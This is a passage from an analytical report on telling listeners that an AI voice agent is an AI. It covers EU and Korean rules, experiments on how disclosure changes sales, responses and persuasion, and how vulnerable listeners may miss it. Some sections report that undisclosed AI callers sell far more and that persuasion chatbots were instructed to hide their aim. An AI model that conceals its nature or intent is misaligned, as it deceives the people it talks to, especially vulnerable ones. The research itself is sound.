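The AI Act addresses disclosure to vulnerable listeners in a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves. Under Recital 132, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, to the extent that a system "is intended to interact with those groups as well".

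The Commission reads this broadly. Under paragraph 34, vulnerable groups count if the system is intended or reasonably likely to interact with them, and a system that may reach the general public meets that test. An energy company therefore can't disregard vulnerable customers on the grounds that its agent was meant for customers in general. The FTC's principle about targeted groups is narrower.

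Where contact with vulnerable people is foreseeable, paragraph 35 calls for the provider to adapt the information to ensure their "full understanding". A provider would not meet this demanding standard if Mr Dunne heard the disclosure but misunderstood it.

Under paragraph 40, one prominent notice is "likely to suffice in most instances", but periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" in riskier contexts. The Commission's examples include systems that interact with children, older people, disabled people and people with lower literacy. The Commission also lists AI companions to which people may become attached, and fields where users are more likely to be misled, such as insurance, financial advice, health advice and complaints. A wellbeing service for older people who live alone could qualify on several of these grounds.

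The paragraph ends with a firmer instruction, which requires the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature or "it can be reasonably assumed from the exchanges" that the person is likely to be confused about it. Unlike Utah's law, this covers Mr Dunne's question about Anna's journey home, because someone who understood that Anna was software would be unlikely to ask it.

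Under paragraph 39, however, disclosures should be proportionate and suit the context and audience, so that they do not disrupt the conversation or lead people to stop noticing them. The Commission calls this habituation "banner blindness", a term from web design, but offers no evidence on whether spoken reminders cause it. Still, repeating the disclosure every thirty seconds would go against this part of the guidelines.

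### When the AI is obvious

A provider that wants to skip the disclosure because its agent is obviously an AI must show that the exception applies. The Commission takes the test from EU consumer law, where courts ask how an "average consumer" would understand a product or advertisement. Under paragraph 44, the provider first identifies the audience that the agent is intended and reasonably likely to reach. It then assesses how well informed, observant and careful an average member of that audience would be in the circumstances.

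The answer depends on the audience. The provider of an agent that phones only software engineers about server faults may assume that they know a good deal. If the audience is likely to include older people, children or disabled people, the provider must assume that its average member is less aware. The audience's digital literacy, language and culture also matter.

Under paragraph 45, the exception applies only when there is "almost no doubt left" for that average person. The more human the voice sounds, the less obvious it is that the caller is an AI. It isn't enough that most people know AI callers exist, because they may not recognise one when it calls.

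According to the Commission, a provider can't rely on the exception if the public can use the system and the public includes vulnerable people for whom the AI is less obvious, even if the average listener would realize they were talking to an AI. A provider could argue in court that this departs from Article 50(1), which refers to a reasonably well-informed person.

The dispute would matter to a company like the Chinese lender that Choi and colleagues studied, whose synthetic voice was easy to recognise and whose borrowers were 27 on average. In the EU, such a lender might persuade a court that its AI was obvious to the average borrower, but on the Commission's reading it would still have to disclose because some borrowers will be older or disabled. The disclosure takes about two seconds to say, so the exception is hardly worth defending.

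### How often, and for whom

The Commission gives no interval for "periodic" reminders. Paragraph 37 associates them with longer interactions, particularly after an interruption or when the agent's role changes, such as when a call about a bill becomes a complaint. The paragraph doesn't define a long interaction. Reed Smith also lists how often to disclose among the points the Commission has not fully explained.

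The paragraphs are also hard to reconcile. Under paragraph 34, any system that may reach the general public is likely to reach vulnerable people. If that were enough to trigger reminders under paragraph 40, nearly every consumer service would need them, and a single notice could hardly suffice "in most instances". It makes more sense to design the opening disclosure with possible vulnerable listeners in mind, and to add reminders when such listeners are numerous or the subject is risky. A regulator could still require reminders wherever vulnerable people are likely to be among the listeners, since paragraph 40 does not rule that out.

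Most of the guidance is about adapting disclosure to an audience. The Commission refers repeatedly to "target" and "foreseeable" audiences, which a provider can assess before the agent makes any calls. Only the end of paragraph 40 depends on the individual, and it is triggered by something that happens in the conversation. The agent has to detect Mr Dunne's odd question, but it doesn't have to work out that he is 79 or has a poor memory.

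The Commission therefore doesn't require an agent to estimate anyone's vulnerability. Whether a company may choose to do so depends partly on other EU limits on profiling and on exploiting vulnerable people. If the agent inferred emotions from the sound of a voice, Article 50(3) would also require the deployer to tell listeners about that. This duty wouldn't apply if the agent detected confusion from the words alone.

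### An insurer's renewal calls

Suppose an invented insurer, Calder Mutual, buys a voice agent and has it phone every household policyholder a month before the policy expires. The agent quotes a new price, answers questions and asks whether the customer wants to renew. A typical call lasts four minutes.

Article 50(1) applies because the agent holds a conversation, even though the customer did not start it. The exception for cases where it is obvious that the speaker is an AI does not apply, since the voice sounds human and the policyholders include people of all ages. The supplier is responsible for the disclosure unless Calder has changed or rebranded the system enough to become the provider. The contract should specify who maintains the wording and prevent either company from removing it without telling the other.

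| Moment in the call | What the agent does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Says "I'm an AI, not a person. I'm calling for Calder Mutual about renewing your home insurance." | Binding: Article 50 for the AI, consumer law for the company and purpose |
| Customer talks over the opening | Waits, then repeats it | Article 50(5), as the Commission reads "clear" |
| Customer's daughter takes the telephone | Discloses to her as well | Article 50(5), as the Commission reads "first interaction" |
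| Customer asks "Are you real?" | Answers that it is an AI | Guidance, paragraph 40 |
| Customer asks if it is busy in the office today | Gently explains that it is an AI | Guidance, paragraph 40 |
| Just before the customer accepts the price | Gives a short reminder | Guidance, paragraph 40, though the moment is Calder's choice |

The last row needs the most judgement. Calder has two reasons to include a reminder, because insurance is one of the risky fields in paragraph 40 and some policyholders will be older or disabled. Paragraph 31 mentions repeating the disclosure at key steps such as authorisation, but it refers to the people who instruct the agent, who here are Calder's own staff. The customer's "yes" is still a sensible moment for a reminder because a misunderstanding at that point could cost money. A further scheduled reminder in a four-minute call would probably irritate customers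 more than it helped them understand.

Calder knows its customers' dates of birth, but it can do everything in the table without using them. Every policyholder would hear the same opening and reminder, and only those who asked or seemed confused would hear more. If Calder ran a separate campaign for residents of retirement housing, the guidelines would support plainer wording or an extra reminder for everyone in that campaign.

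### How South Korea's law compares

South Korea, the home of CareCall, imposes lighter duties. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (Eichen, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). Businesses must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and must label the output. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the label must either be perceptible to people or be machine-readable and accompanied at least once by a notification, such as a text or voice message.

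The prior notice may do little for forgetful listeners, who may not remember a contract they signed months before the call. CCIA (2025), a technology trade group, reported that the draft enforcement decree allowed businesses to put the notice in a contract or terms of use. The European Commission considers a notice that appears only there insufficient.

South Korea, however, addresses vulnerable users in a binding decree, while the EU does so only in a recital and guidance. When the output is a deepfake, the business must consider the age, physical abilities and social circumstances of its main users when deciding how to give notice. The penalties are much smaller than in the EU. At the draft stage, the law firm BKL put the maximum fine for failing to give prior notice at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the Korean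 ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm.

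## What telling people changes, by wording and timing

Disclosure laws rest on the idea that people will act differently once they know a caller is an AI. The evidence for this is mixed. On sales calls, an early disclosure has deterred most buyers. In text chats about politics, a prominent AI label did not affect how far people changed their minds, but telling them what the AI was trying to do roughly halved the change. These experiments studied customers, workers and the general public, not vulnerable listeners in particular.

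### Sales calls with and without disclosure

The best-known experiment, reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), is now old. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a tightly scripted sales call from a person or an AI. This is the loan-renewal experiment that Choi and colleagues mention. Some of the human callers were proficient and others inexperienced. According to a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, 2019), the AI disclosed that it was an AI at the beginning of the conversation, after the conversation, after the purchase, or never.

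When the AI never disclosed that it was artificial, it sold as well as the proficient workers and far better than the inexperienced ones. Disclosing this before the conversation reduced the purchase rate by about 80%, so 100 calls that would have produced ten sales without disclosure would have produced about two with it.

Calls also became much shorter. Hang-ups alone do not explain the lost sales, because the result held when Luo and colleagues controlled for them. Customers who knew they were talking to an AI were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent as the AI that did not disclose what it was. Customers with earlier experience of AI reacted less strongly.

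Sales fell less when the disclosure came later. This is unsurprising when it comes after the purchase, because by then it is too late to influence the customer's decision or help them make it.

### What the seller gains from silence

On these figures, a company that doesn't disclose its AI caller sells about five times as much per call as one that discloses at the start. If both are selling the same loan, the honest company loses business to the other. Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot* (2020), a press release from Luo's university, presented the finding almost as sales advice. A seller who has to disclose still has reason to do it late, quickly or in vague words such as "virtual assistant".

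Companies that lose sales by disclosing also have an incentive to call more people. INFORMS notes that each additional AI conversation costs almost nothing, so a company could recover those sales by calling five times as many people. A disclosure rule without limits on calling might then leave people like Mr Dunne with more calls to answer.

Luo and colleagues interpret the lost sales as the result of prejudice against machines. If the loan was a good one, some customers did lose by refusing it. But a customer who would have refused an AI, and agreed only because the caller seemed to be a person, bought under a misunderstanding, so the company has no claim to that sale.

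### A newer experiment with truck drivers

Not every operator should expect a fall of 80%. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) ran a field experiment on a Chinese freight platform whose AI dispatcher telephoned 11,000 truck drivers to offer them loads. One group heard a plain voice that did not disclose it was an AI, and a second heard the same voice disclose this at the start. Three more groups heard no disclosure, but the voice used interjections such as "well", fillers such as "that, uh", or both. The sixth group heard the disclosure in a voice that used both interjections and fillers.

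According to the published summary, disclosure reduced the probability of a response by around 11%. The regression tables in Xu, Dai and Yan's online appendix show that this means 11 percentage points, from a baseline of roughly 85%. Disclosure made no clear difference to call length or to drivers' interest in the load. The estimate for interest is a rise of 0.8 points, give or take about three.

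The drivers had more to gain from the call than the loan customers did. A driver with an empty truck wants a load and may not care much who offers it, while a customer who hears a sales pitch from a machine loses little by hanging up. The two experiments also measured different outcomes, and responding to a caller is a much smaller commitment than taking out a loan.

Studies that compare AI and human callers without testing disclosure fit this explanation. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, and applicants rated the two kinds of interview about the same. In debt collection, where the call can only cost the listener money, Choi and colleagues found AI substantially less effective than human callers. A year later, borrowers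 first called by the AI had still repaid slightly less than those called only by people. Borrowers could tell from the voice that the caller was an AI, which may explain the difference, but the AI may also have been worse at the job.

The fillers in the freight experiment should worry anyone designing a disclosure, because they may have undermined it. With both interjections and fillers, the response rate was 7 points higher than with the plain voice. Adding the disclosure reduced that gain by about 5.5 points. Compared with the plain, undisclosed voice, the response rate was then about the same, and drivers' interest in the load was 15 points higher. Xu, Dai and Yan attribute the improvement to greater trust, and report that drivers told the more human-sounding agent more about themselves. But the hesitations may also have led some drivers to stop believing, or forget, that they were talking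 to an AI. Response rates and interest in a load don't show whether drivers trusted the AI or mistook it for a person.

Both call experiments predate current voice agents. The freight company's follow-up records end in December 2022, when automated callers of this kind followed a script and had little ability to depart from it. An agent that can answer objections well may lose fewer people after disclosing that it is artificial.

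### Disclosing identity and disclosing intent

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a text-chat experiment that separates the fact that a speaker is an AI from the fact that it is trying to persuade. It was published on 13 August 2026, days after the EU's disclosure duty began to apply. Each of the 1,500 participants, all UK adults, rated their support for one of 60 policies, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and then rated their support again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal.

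A third of the participants saw an ordinary chat window. Another third first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which described the chatbot as "an AI chatbot, not a person". They had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The remaining participants saw the same card with an added warning: "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The warning named the policy the chatbot would promote, quoted its instructions, and revealed that the chatbot was meant to hide its aim. Their banner also mentioned that aim. The chatbot was the same for everyone and had no information about which card a participant had seen.

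| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| Identity disclosure | 13.1 points |
| Identity and intent disclosure | 6.3 points |

The researchers had preregistered that they would treat any difference within 3.7 points either way as negligible, and the effect of the identity label fell within that range. Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw only the label recalled it correctly. The intent disclosure roughly halved persuasion, and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. People who read it searched harder for flaws in the arguments and rated the chatbot about five points colder, but did not become noticeably angrier.

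A full page of instructions would be too long for a telephone call, and the design can't show which part of the card had the effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, suggest that a shorter warning may be enough. In two text experiments with 3,208 Americans, they tested a general warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side. One experiment compared it with a version that also stated the chatbot's specific aim. The warnings reduced belief change by 48% overall, and the general version alone reduced it by 46%. Adding the specific aim made no significant difference, though the estimates were too imprecise to show that the two versions work equally well. Even the general warning is 57 words long and would take more than twenty seconds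 to say.

Warnings may protect people less against sales pitches than against political persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), frequent readers chose an e-book, in most conditions with a chatbot's help. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", and when the chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2% of people chose one. With a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book, 55.5% did. The difference was not statistically significant, though the data are also compatible with a fall of about twelve points. The political warnings may have worked better because they described how the chatbot would behave, whereas the label marked some products as promoted. Or people may not mind a sales pitch for a book they expect to enjoy. Either way, an energy company can't assume that saying "I'm calling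 to sell you a tariff" will halve the persuasive effect of the call.

Halving the AI's persuasiveness also doesn't necessarily improve people's decisions, because someone who discounts correct facts may end up less well informed. Orchinik and Rand raise this problem and want future warnings to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

### Why a label can stop sales and leave arguments untouched

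Identity disclosure changed a great deal in the sales experiment and almost nothing in the British one, but the two measured different decisions. Customers on the sales calls could refuse to deal with a machine, and many did so by hanging up, cutting the conversation short or declining the loan. The British participants had agreed to take part in a study and had to complete two rounds of chat before they could continue. That design measures how far the arguments move people who stay, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say it can't capture whether a disclosure would make people avoid the conversation.

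The participants also differed in what they already knew. The loan customers apparently took the undisclosed AI for a person. In the British experiment, 98–99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no label, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing one. The identity disclosure was therefore news to almost no one in that experiment, but it would be news to listeners on a call with a convincing voice.

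That leaves open whether a label would weaken the arguments for someone who had truly believed the speaker was human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025) that suggests it would not. Conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person. That was also a study of changing beliefs, so it doesn't show what happens when money is at stake. The loan customers who stayed on the line still bought less, perhaps partly because they gave the AI's claims less credit.

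Telling Mr Dunne "I'm an AI, not a person" gives him a reason to end the call if he doesn't want to talk to a machine. If he stays on the line, it may do little to protect him from a persuasive argument for a two-year tariff. Telling him "I'm calling to sell you a new contract" is more likely to help with that.

### The choice of words

None of these experiments compared "AI", "virtual assistant" and "automated" on a call, so the choice among them rests mostly on reasoning. "Automated" makes clear that no person is speaking, but people used to older phone systems expect a recording or a menu, so the word may not seem to fit a voice that answers back. "Virtual assistant" could describe a human job. "AI" is the most accurate of the three, and adding "not a person" helps a listener who is unsure what AI means. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card used almost exactly this wording, but the result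 is weak evidence for the words themselves, because nearly everyone knew what they were talking to whether or not they saw the card.

The script the truck drivers heard was much less clear. The agent introduced itself with a Chinese phrase that Xu, Dai and Yan translate as "AI customer service" but whose literal meaning is closer to "smart customer service". It then said, "I am the dispatcher". A driver could reasonably have concluded that a person had come on the line, or that the first phrase was the name of a department. The 11-point fall is therefore the effect of an unclear disclosure, and a clear one might have put off more drivers.

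Dropping "I" from an AI's disclosure would probably achieve little. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 used a simulated language model that answered in text or in text with speech, and called itself "I" or "the system". Using "I" raised accuracy ratings and lowered risk ratings in only one of the contexts tested. Adding speech mattered more, because it made the system seem more human and its information more accurate. A spoken disclosure therefore has to counteract the credibility that the voice adds.

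A company might also explain why it is using an AI. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a trial in which an AI voice agent would phone 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half would hear the standard introduction, and half would also hear a reason for using the AI, such as an earlier appointment. The trial would measure bookings, transfers to staff and early hang-ups. It was due to finish in December 2025, but its registry entry contains no results. The explanation could keep people on the line by reassuring them, whether or not they understood that the caller was an AI, so a good result would not by itself make it a better disclosure.

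### Before the call, at the start, or after

The best time to disclose differs for the seller and the listener. In the sales experiment, disclosure at the start of the call lost the company the most sales, but it let the customer use that information throughout the call.

Telling people before a conversation starts may reduce their trust less than telling them during it. *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a text-based sales chatbot. Disclosure during the chat reduced people's trust in the company, which in turn reduced their intention to buy. In the third experiment, this happened mainly among people who strongly believed that humans are superior to other kinds of being. Their trust did not fall when they learned before the chat that they would be dealing with an AI.

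This appears to conflict with Luo and colleagues, who found the largest loss when disclosure came "before" the conversation. But their loan customers heard the disclosure on a call they had not expected, while De Cicco and colleagues' participants learned of it at an earlier stage, before the chat. For an outbound call, the nearest equivalent would be a text message or letter the day before saying that an AI will ring, which none of these experiments tested. Such notice would give listeners time to think, or to ask a relative what an AI is, but someone who had forgotten the notice would still need the spoken disclosure.

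De Cicco and colleagues' second experiment found, like the freight study, that a more sociable style removed the negative effect of disclosure. They recommend this style to companies as a way to be transparent without losing trust. But if listeners are unsure what the caller is, a chatty manner gives them a reason to think it is human.

None of these studies tested a second disclosure just before the listener agrees to something, the moment Calder Mutual chose for its reminder.

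### Whether repetition wears off

Research on computer security warnings has found that people pay less attention each time a warning reappears unchanged, and that varying its appearance slows the decline. Spoken reminders may work differently, because listeners can't dismiss them with a click, though they can stop paying attention until the reminder ends. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect of their intent disclosure may also weaken as people get used to it. Their participants had only one conversation each, so the experiment could not test this.

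Two disclosures on a single four-minute call are unlikely to cause habituation. The risk is greater for a service that calls every week with the same opening sentence, because by the tenth week listeners may have stopped paying attention to it. If the research on security warnings carries over, changing the wording from time to time would help, provided each version is equally plain.

In De Cicco and colleagues' experiments, reminders that the agent was artificial reduced trust in the company even among participants who already knew. If an operator's ratings fall after it adds reminders, that doesn't show its customers had been deceived.

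### When a reminder may hurt

For lonely or distressed people, the objection to reminders is more serious than lost trust in a company. In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that the regular reminders New York and California require of companion chatbots could fail or do harm. Their argument is summarized in a UW-Milwaukee press release, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

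Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that people in relationships with chatbots generally know what they are talking to and become attached anyway, whereas the laws assume that people become attached because they lose sight of what a chatbot is. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment it is supposed to prevent. It could also hurt someone who feels isolated, and whose main comfort is a chatbot, by repeating that no person is there. The researchers fear that, in the worst case, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They point to such a wish in the final message of a young person who died, but that is not evidence that a reminder played any part.

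Interviews and users' accounts support the first half of the argument. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), users described conversations with AI as emotionally important even though they knew it was artificial. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, reported feeling "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else. That sadness came from knowing the companion was an AI and from having no one to talk to. The account doesn't show how much worse a reminder would have made the participant feel.

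An opinion article in Undark (2025) drew the opposite conclusion, calling for frequent reminders in emotionally sensitive conversations instead of a single disclosure, along with a clear account of the system's limits. It also recommended that chatbots direct people to human support when they show signs of despair or self-harm. Reminders are kinder when they also offer a person to talk to. Neither side cites an experiment that randomly assigned distressed people to receive reminders or not. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that she and Laestadius want researchers to study how reminders are phrased and how they affect emotional dependence.

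The argument is also narrower than call designers may assume, because Laestadius directs it at "users who knowingly seek out a chatbot", and a person who answers an outbound call has not sought one out. If Mr Dunne asks Anna whether she has far to travel home, he may think she is human, and he needs to know that she isn't. The truth might disappoint him, but letting him think a woman named Anna is fond of him would be worse, particularly when the agent is about to ask him to sign a contract.

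Wellbeing calls are closer to the conversations Laestadius and Campos-Castillo had in mind. An older person who knows that their weekly caller is a bot gains little from being reminded while talking about a dead husband. The two researchers think reminders are probably less harmful when the conversation is less intense, which favours giving them at the start of a call rather than in the middle. They also want research on when to pause reminders. Until that research exists, an agent could disclose at the start of each call, and again only if the listener asks or seems to think it is human.

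### Which steps the experiments measured

A disclosure has to be heard, understood, remembered and used. Most of the experiments measured its use.

| Experiment | Medium | What it measured | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Telephone | Purchases, call length | Used |
| Xu, Dai and Yan | Telephone | Response, call length, interest in a load | Used |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Text | Whether people knew it was an AI; recall of the label; change of opinion | Understood, remembered for a few minutes, used |
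| Orchinik and Rand | Text | Change of opinion | Used |
| Salvi and colleagues | Text | Choice of book; whether people could identify promoted books | Used, and partly understood |
| De Cicco and colleagues | Text | Trust in the company, intention to buy | Used |

Text experiments don't really test hearing, because a card can stay on the screen until the participant has read it. Researchers have hardly measured the first three steps on calls, which makes the results for the fourth harder to interpret. The 11-point fall among truck drivers is an average over everyone whose call included the disclosure. Perhaps all of them understood it and few cared, or perhaps half missed it and the effect on the rest was twice as large. An operator who saw the same figure in its own records could not tell from it whether to change the wording.

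## Which listeners are likely to miss or misread a disclosure

If half the truck drivers missed the dispatcher's disclosure, the freight company would need to know which ones and why. Laws tend to list vulnerable groups, such as children, older people and disabled people, but a list doesn't tell a designer what to change. One man of 79 might need a slower opening because his hearing is poor, another might need a reminder because he forgets, and a third might need the same disclosure as a man of 40.

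### Vulnerability as a changing state

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, describes a vulnerable customer in its 2021 guidance as someone whose circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm doesn't take enough care. It lists four drivers of vulnerability: health, life events, resilience (the ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock) and capability (knowledge, skills and confidence). The FCA wrote the guidance for firms such as banks and insurers, but each driver can also disrupt particular steps of an AI caller's disclosure.

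| FCA driver | Examples | Steps most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Hearing loss, dementia, mental illness | Hearing, remembering, using |
| Life events | Bereavement, redundancy, caring for a relative | Remembering, using |
| Resilience | Debt, low savings, erratic income | Using |
| Capability | Poor literacy, limited English, few digital skills | Understanding |

These drivers come and go. The FCA's surveys found at least one characteristic of vulnerability in 46% of UK adults in February 2020 and in 53% that October, seven months into the pandemic, although very few people had changed age group in that time. A 45-year-old woman whose husband has just died wouldn't appear on a list of vulnerable groups, but for a few months she may agree to things on the phone that she would normally refuse.

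But a category that includes half of all adults is too broad to identify the few who need extra help, and an operator can't easily see most of the drivers. Northgate Energy has Mr Dunne's date of birth but probably doesn't know that he has trouble hearing. Some services combine the two approaches. The Asia Business Daily reports that Yangcheon, a district of Seoul that uses AI check-in calls from SK Telecom, gives priority to people over 50 who live alone in poor housing, such as semi-basement rooms.

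### What CareCall's users took the caller to be

The best evidence on calls to people in such circumstances comes from CareCall, Naver's welfare service. *CareCall* (2020) describes the service's first version, which called people twice a day with yes-or-no questions about Covid symptoms. Since November 2021, a version built on a language model has held open-ended conversations, usually once a week, and staff check the recordings for signs of trouble. It now calls tens of thousands of older people, according to The Star's *'They said AI saved me'* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report.

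Users agree to these calls in advance, so in principle they learn that the caller is an AI before the first call. In *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*, Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023) observed focus groups with 14 users in Seoul and interviewed five users, five people who monitored the calls and ten developers. The users seem to have known that the caller was an AI. One was glad of somebody to talk to, "even though it's a machine", and another found an AI more comfortable to talk to because it has no feelings. But all 14 users in the focus groups were in their fifties or sixties and had missed few calls, so they were probably among the users least likely to be confused.

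*Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,252 call transcripts from 147 people's first ten weeks with the service. Some people had a version that remembered earlier calls, and others had one that didn't. The researchers marked every exchange in which a user treated the agent "as if it were a human being", for example by asking its name or promising to cook it noodles. They found 59 such exchanges in 576 calls with memory and 58 in 676 calls without, or about nine per hundred calls overall. The difference between the versions was not statistically significant.

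That is the closest thing to a count of how often vulnerable people on real calls mistake an agent for a human, but it doesn't measure what they believed. The category includes "You have a great day", which many people would say to a machine out of habit. It leaves out anyone who thought the caller was a woman from the council but gave one-word answers. When the agent asked about her physical therapy, one user laughed and said, "how could you remember that?" She may have been surprised that a machine could remember, or touched that a busy official had remembered.

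The names people give a machine are also weak evidence of whether they understand what it is. The Korea Herald's *Can AI robots replace family?* describes four older people who called their AI companion robots "human" or "family", although they could see the robots in front of them. Jo and Jeong's team also interviewed nine CareCall users aged 61 to 81, and several themselves distinguished the AI from a person. "I know it's just an AI, but I'm comforted," one said. However, eight of the nine had been taking the calls for ten months, so they had time to work out what was calling even if they had misunderstood at first.

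Other users knew that no person was speaking but thought the machine couldn't listen. On her third call, one woman told the agent to "stop playing the recording", and on the next four she hung up without a word. She would have learned nothing new from "I'm an AI, not a person". Hearing "I'm a computer, but you can talk to me and I'll answer" might have kept her on the line.

The way the agent talks also undermines whatever users learned when they enrolled. Naver Cloud advertises that CareCall talks like a real person, and its makers modelled its style on a social worker's. Developers told Jo and Epstein's team that they feared it would confuse people by suggesting going to karaoke or hiking together, and that they had struggled to stop it. In the later transcripts, it tells a user, "Your health is very important to me."

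The research shows that many users understood that the caller was an AI and that some spoke in ways that make it unclear whether they did. Neither team reports asking users, during or just after a call, who or what they thought was calling, so it's unknown what share were mistaken.

### Listeners who may not hear it

In the United States, about one in three people aged 65 to 74 has hearing loss, and nearly half of those over 75 have difficulty hearing, according to the National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders. Older people usually lose high-pitched sounds first, including consonants such as "s" and "f". An ordinary telephone line cuts much of the same range for everybody, and a listener on the phone can't watch the speaker's lips.

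"I'm an AI" may be a poor disclosure for a listener with hearing loss. "AI" is only two brief vowel sounds, and over a bad line "an AI" could be mistaken for a name. Adding "not a person" gives the listener another chance to understand, but a listener who misses the word "not" will hear the opposite. "You're talking to a computer" avoids both problems. This is an inference from how speech and telephones work, since no published experiment appears to have measured how often people with hearing loss catch an AI disclosure on a call.

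In CareCall's transcripts, Jo and colleagues counted 290 exchanges in which a user ignored a question, answered an open question with yes or no, or hung up without explanation. They suspect that many of these happened because the agent and the user talked over each other, though boredom would look the same in a transcript. The Star reports that a loud television, common in older people's homes, can also disrupt the system. If the agent can't make out the user over the noise, the user may not be able to make out the agent. But a 30-year-old who answers on a building site may hear less than Mr Dunne does with his television off.

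A listener who misses the disclosure might still notice that the voice is artificial, but older people and second-language speakers have been worse at noticing. In *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller et al., 2022), 472 people played an online game in which they sorted real recordings from fake ones. Older players were easier to fool, native speakers did better than non-native speakers, and IT professionals did no better than anyone else. The oldest group was also the least selective when people of different ages rated four synthetic voices for *Identifying synthetic voices qualities for conversational agents* (2022).

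AI voices have improved since then, and younger listeners may have lost most of their advantage. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which people correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time, and Bhatti and colleagues' mostly younger listeners couldn't tell AI voices from human ones at all. When nobody can hear the difference, the spoken disclosure matters as much to younger listeners as to older ones.

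### Listeners who may not understand it

People's first response to a disclosure gives some idea of how they understood it. In *How do AI and human users interact?*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues studied 200 customer calls to Korea Telecom from 2022. The agent introduced itself as "Genie, KT AI consultant" and gave an example of how to phrase a request. Customers replied with bare keywords, which is how people talk to machines, in 54% of the calls. They replied in a natural, conversational way in 14% and said nothing in 12%.

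A chatty reply may only be politeness, and silence can have many causes. The company also chose equal numbers of successful and failed calls, so the percentages don't describe its calls in general. These customers had dialled a helpline, where they might expect a machine. On an outbound call, more people would probably respond to Genie as they would to a person.

Listeners who aren't sure can ask, but those who know least about AI may be the least likely to. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 784 people in 49 countries a series of imagined conversations and asked what they would say to find out whether the other party was an AI. Participants asked directly in only 30.9% of the 3,152 answers, and made no explicit attempt to find out in 37.3%. People with more experience of AI asked directly more often. Unlike listeners on a real call, everyone in the study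 had been told to investigate.

Children can know that they are talking to a machine and still believe it has feelings. Flanagan and colleagues (2023) asked 127 American children aged four to eleven about the voice assistant Alexa and a robot vacuum cleaner. The children tended to think that Alexa couldn't feel a tickle but could think and could be upset by unkindness. A child who believes this might understand "I'm an AI" and still stay on the line to avoid hurting the AI's feelings. But Alexa is typically used through a speaker in the home, and no study appears to have tested how children understand an AI that phones them.

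People listening in a second language have more trouble with background noise than native speakers do, because they are less able to guess the words they miss. The abbreviation "AI" can also be unfamiliar. It is "IA" in Spanish, French and Portuguese, so a Spanish speaker who knows what *inteligencia artificial* is may not recognise "AI" in the first seconds of an English call.

The evidence is thinnest for people with intellectual disabilities. No published study seems to have played them a disclosure and checked what they understood. Such a study couldn't rely on asking "Do you understand that I'm an AI?", because some people in this group say "yes" to questions they haven't understood.

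### Listeners who may not remember it

A person with dementia can hear and understand a disclosure but forget it within minutes. Doctors test for this by reading a patient a short story or a list of words and asking them to repeat it immediately and again after a delay. People with early Alzheimer's disease may do reasonably well the first time and very badly the second. Mild cognitive impairment, the stage between normal ageing and dementia, can cause similar lapses. The Star's report describes a 72-year-old with the condition who couldn't name the fruit she had just eaten.

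A feeling can last after a person has forgotten what caused it. *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease* (Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel, 2014) describes an experiment in which 17 people with Alzheimer's and 17 people without it watched sad and happy film clips. The patients soon remembered little or nothing of the clips, but they continued to feel sad or happy. If phone calls work the same way, Mr Dunne could forget that Anna is a computer and still feel that she was kind.

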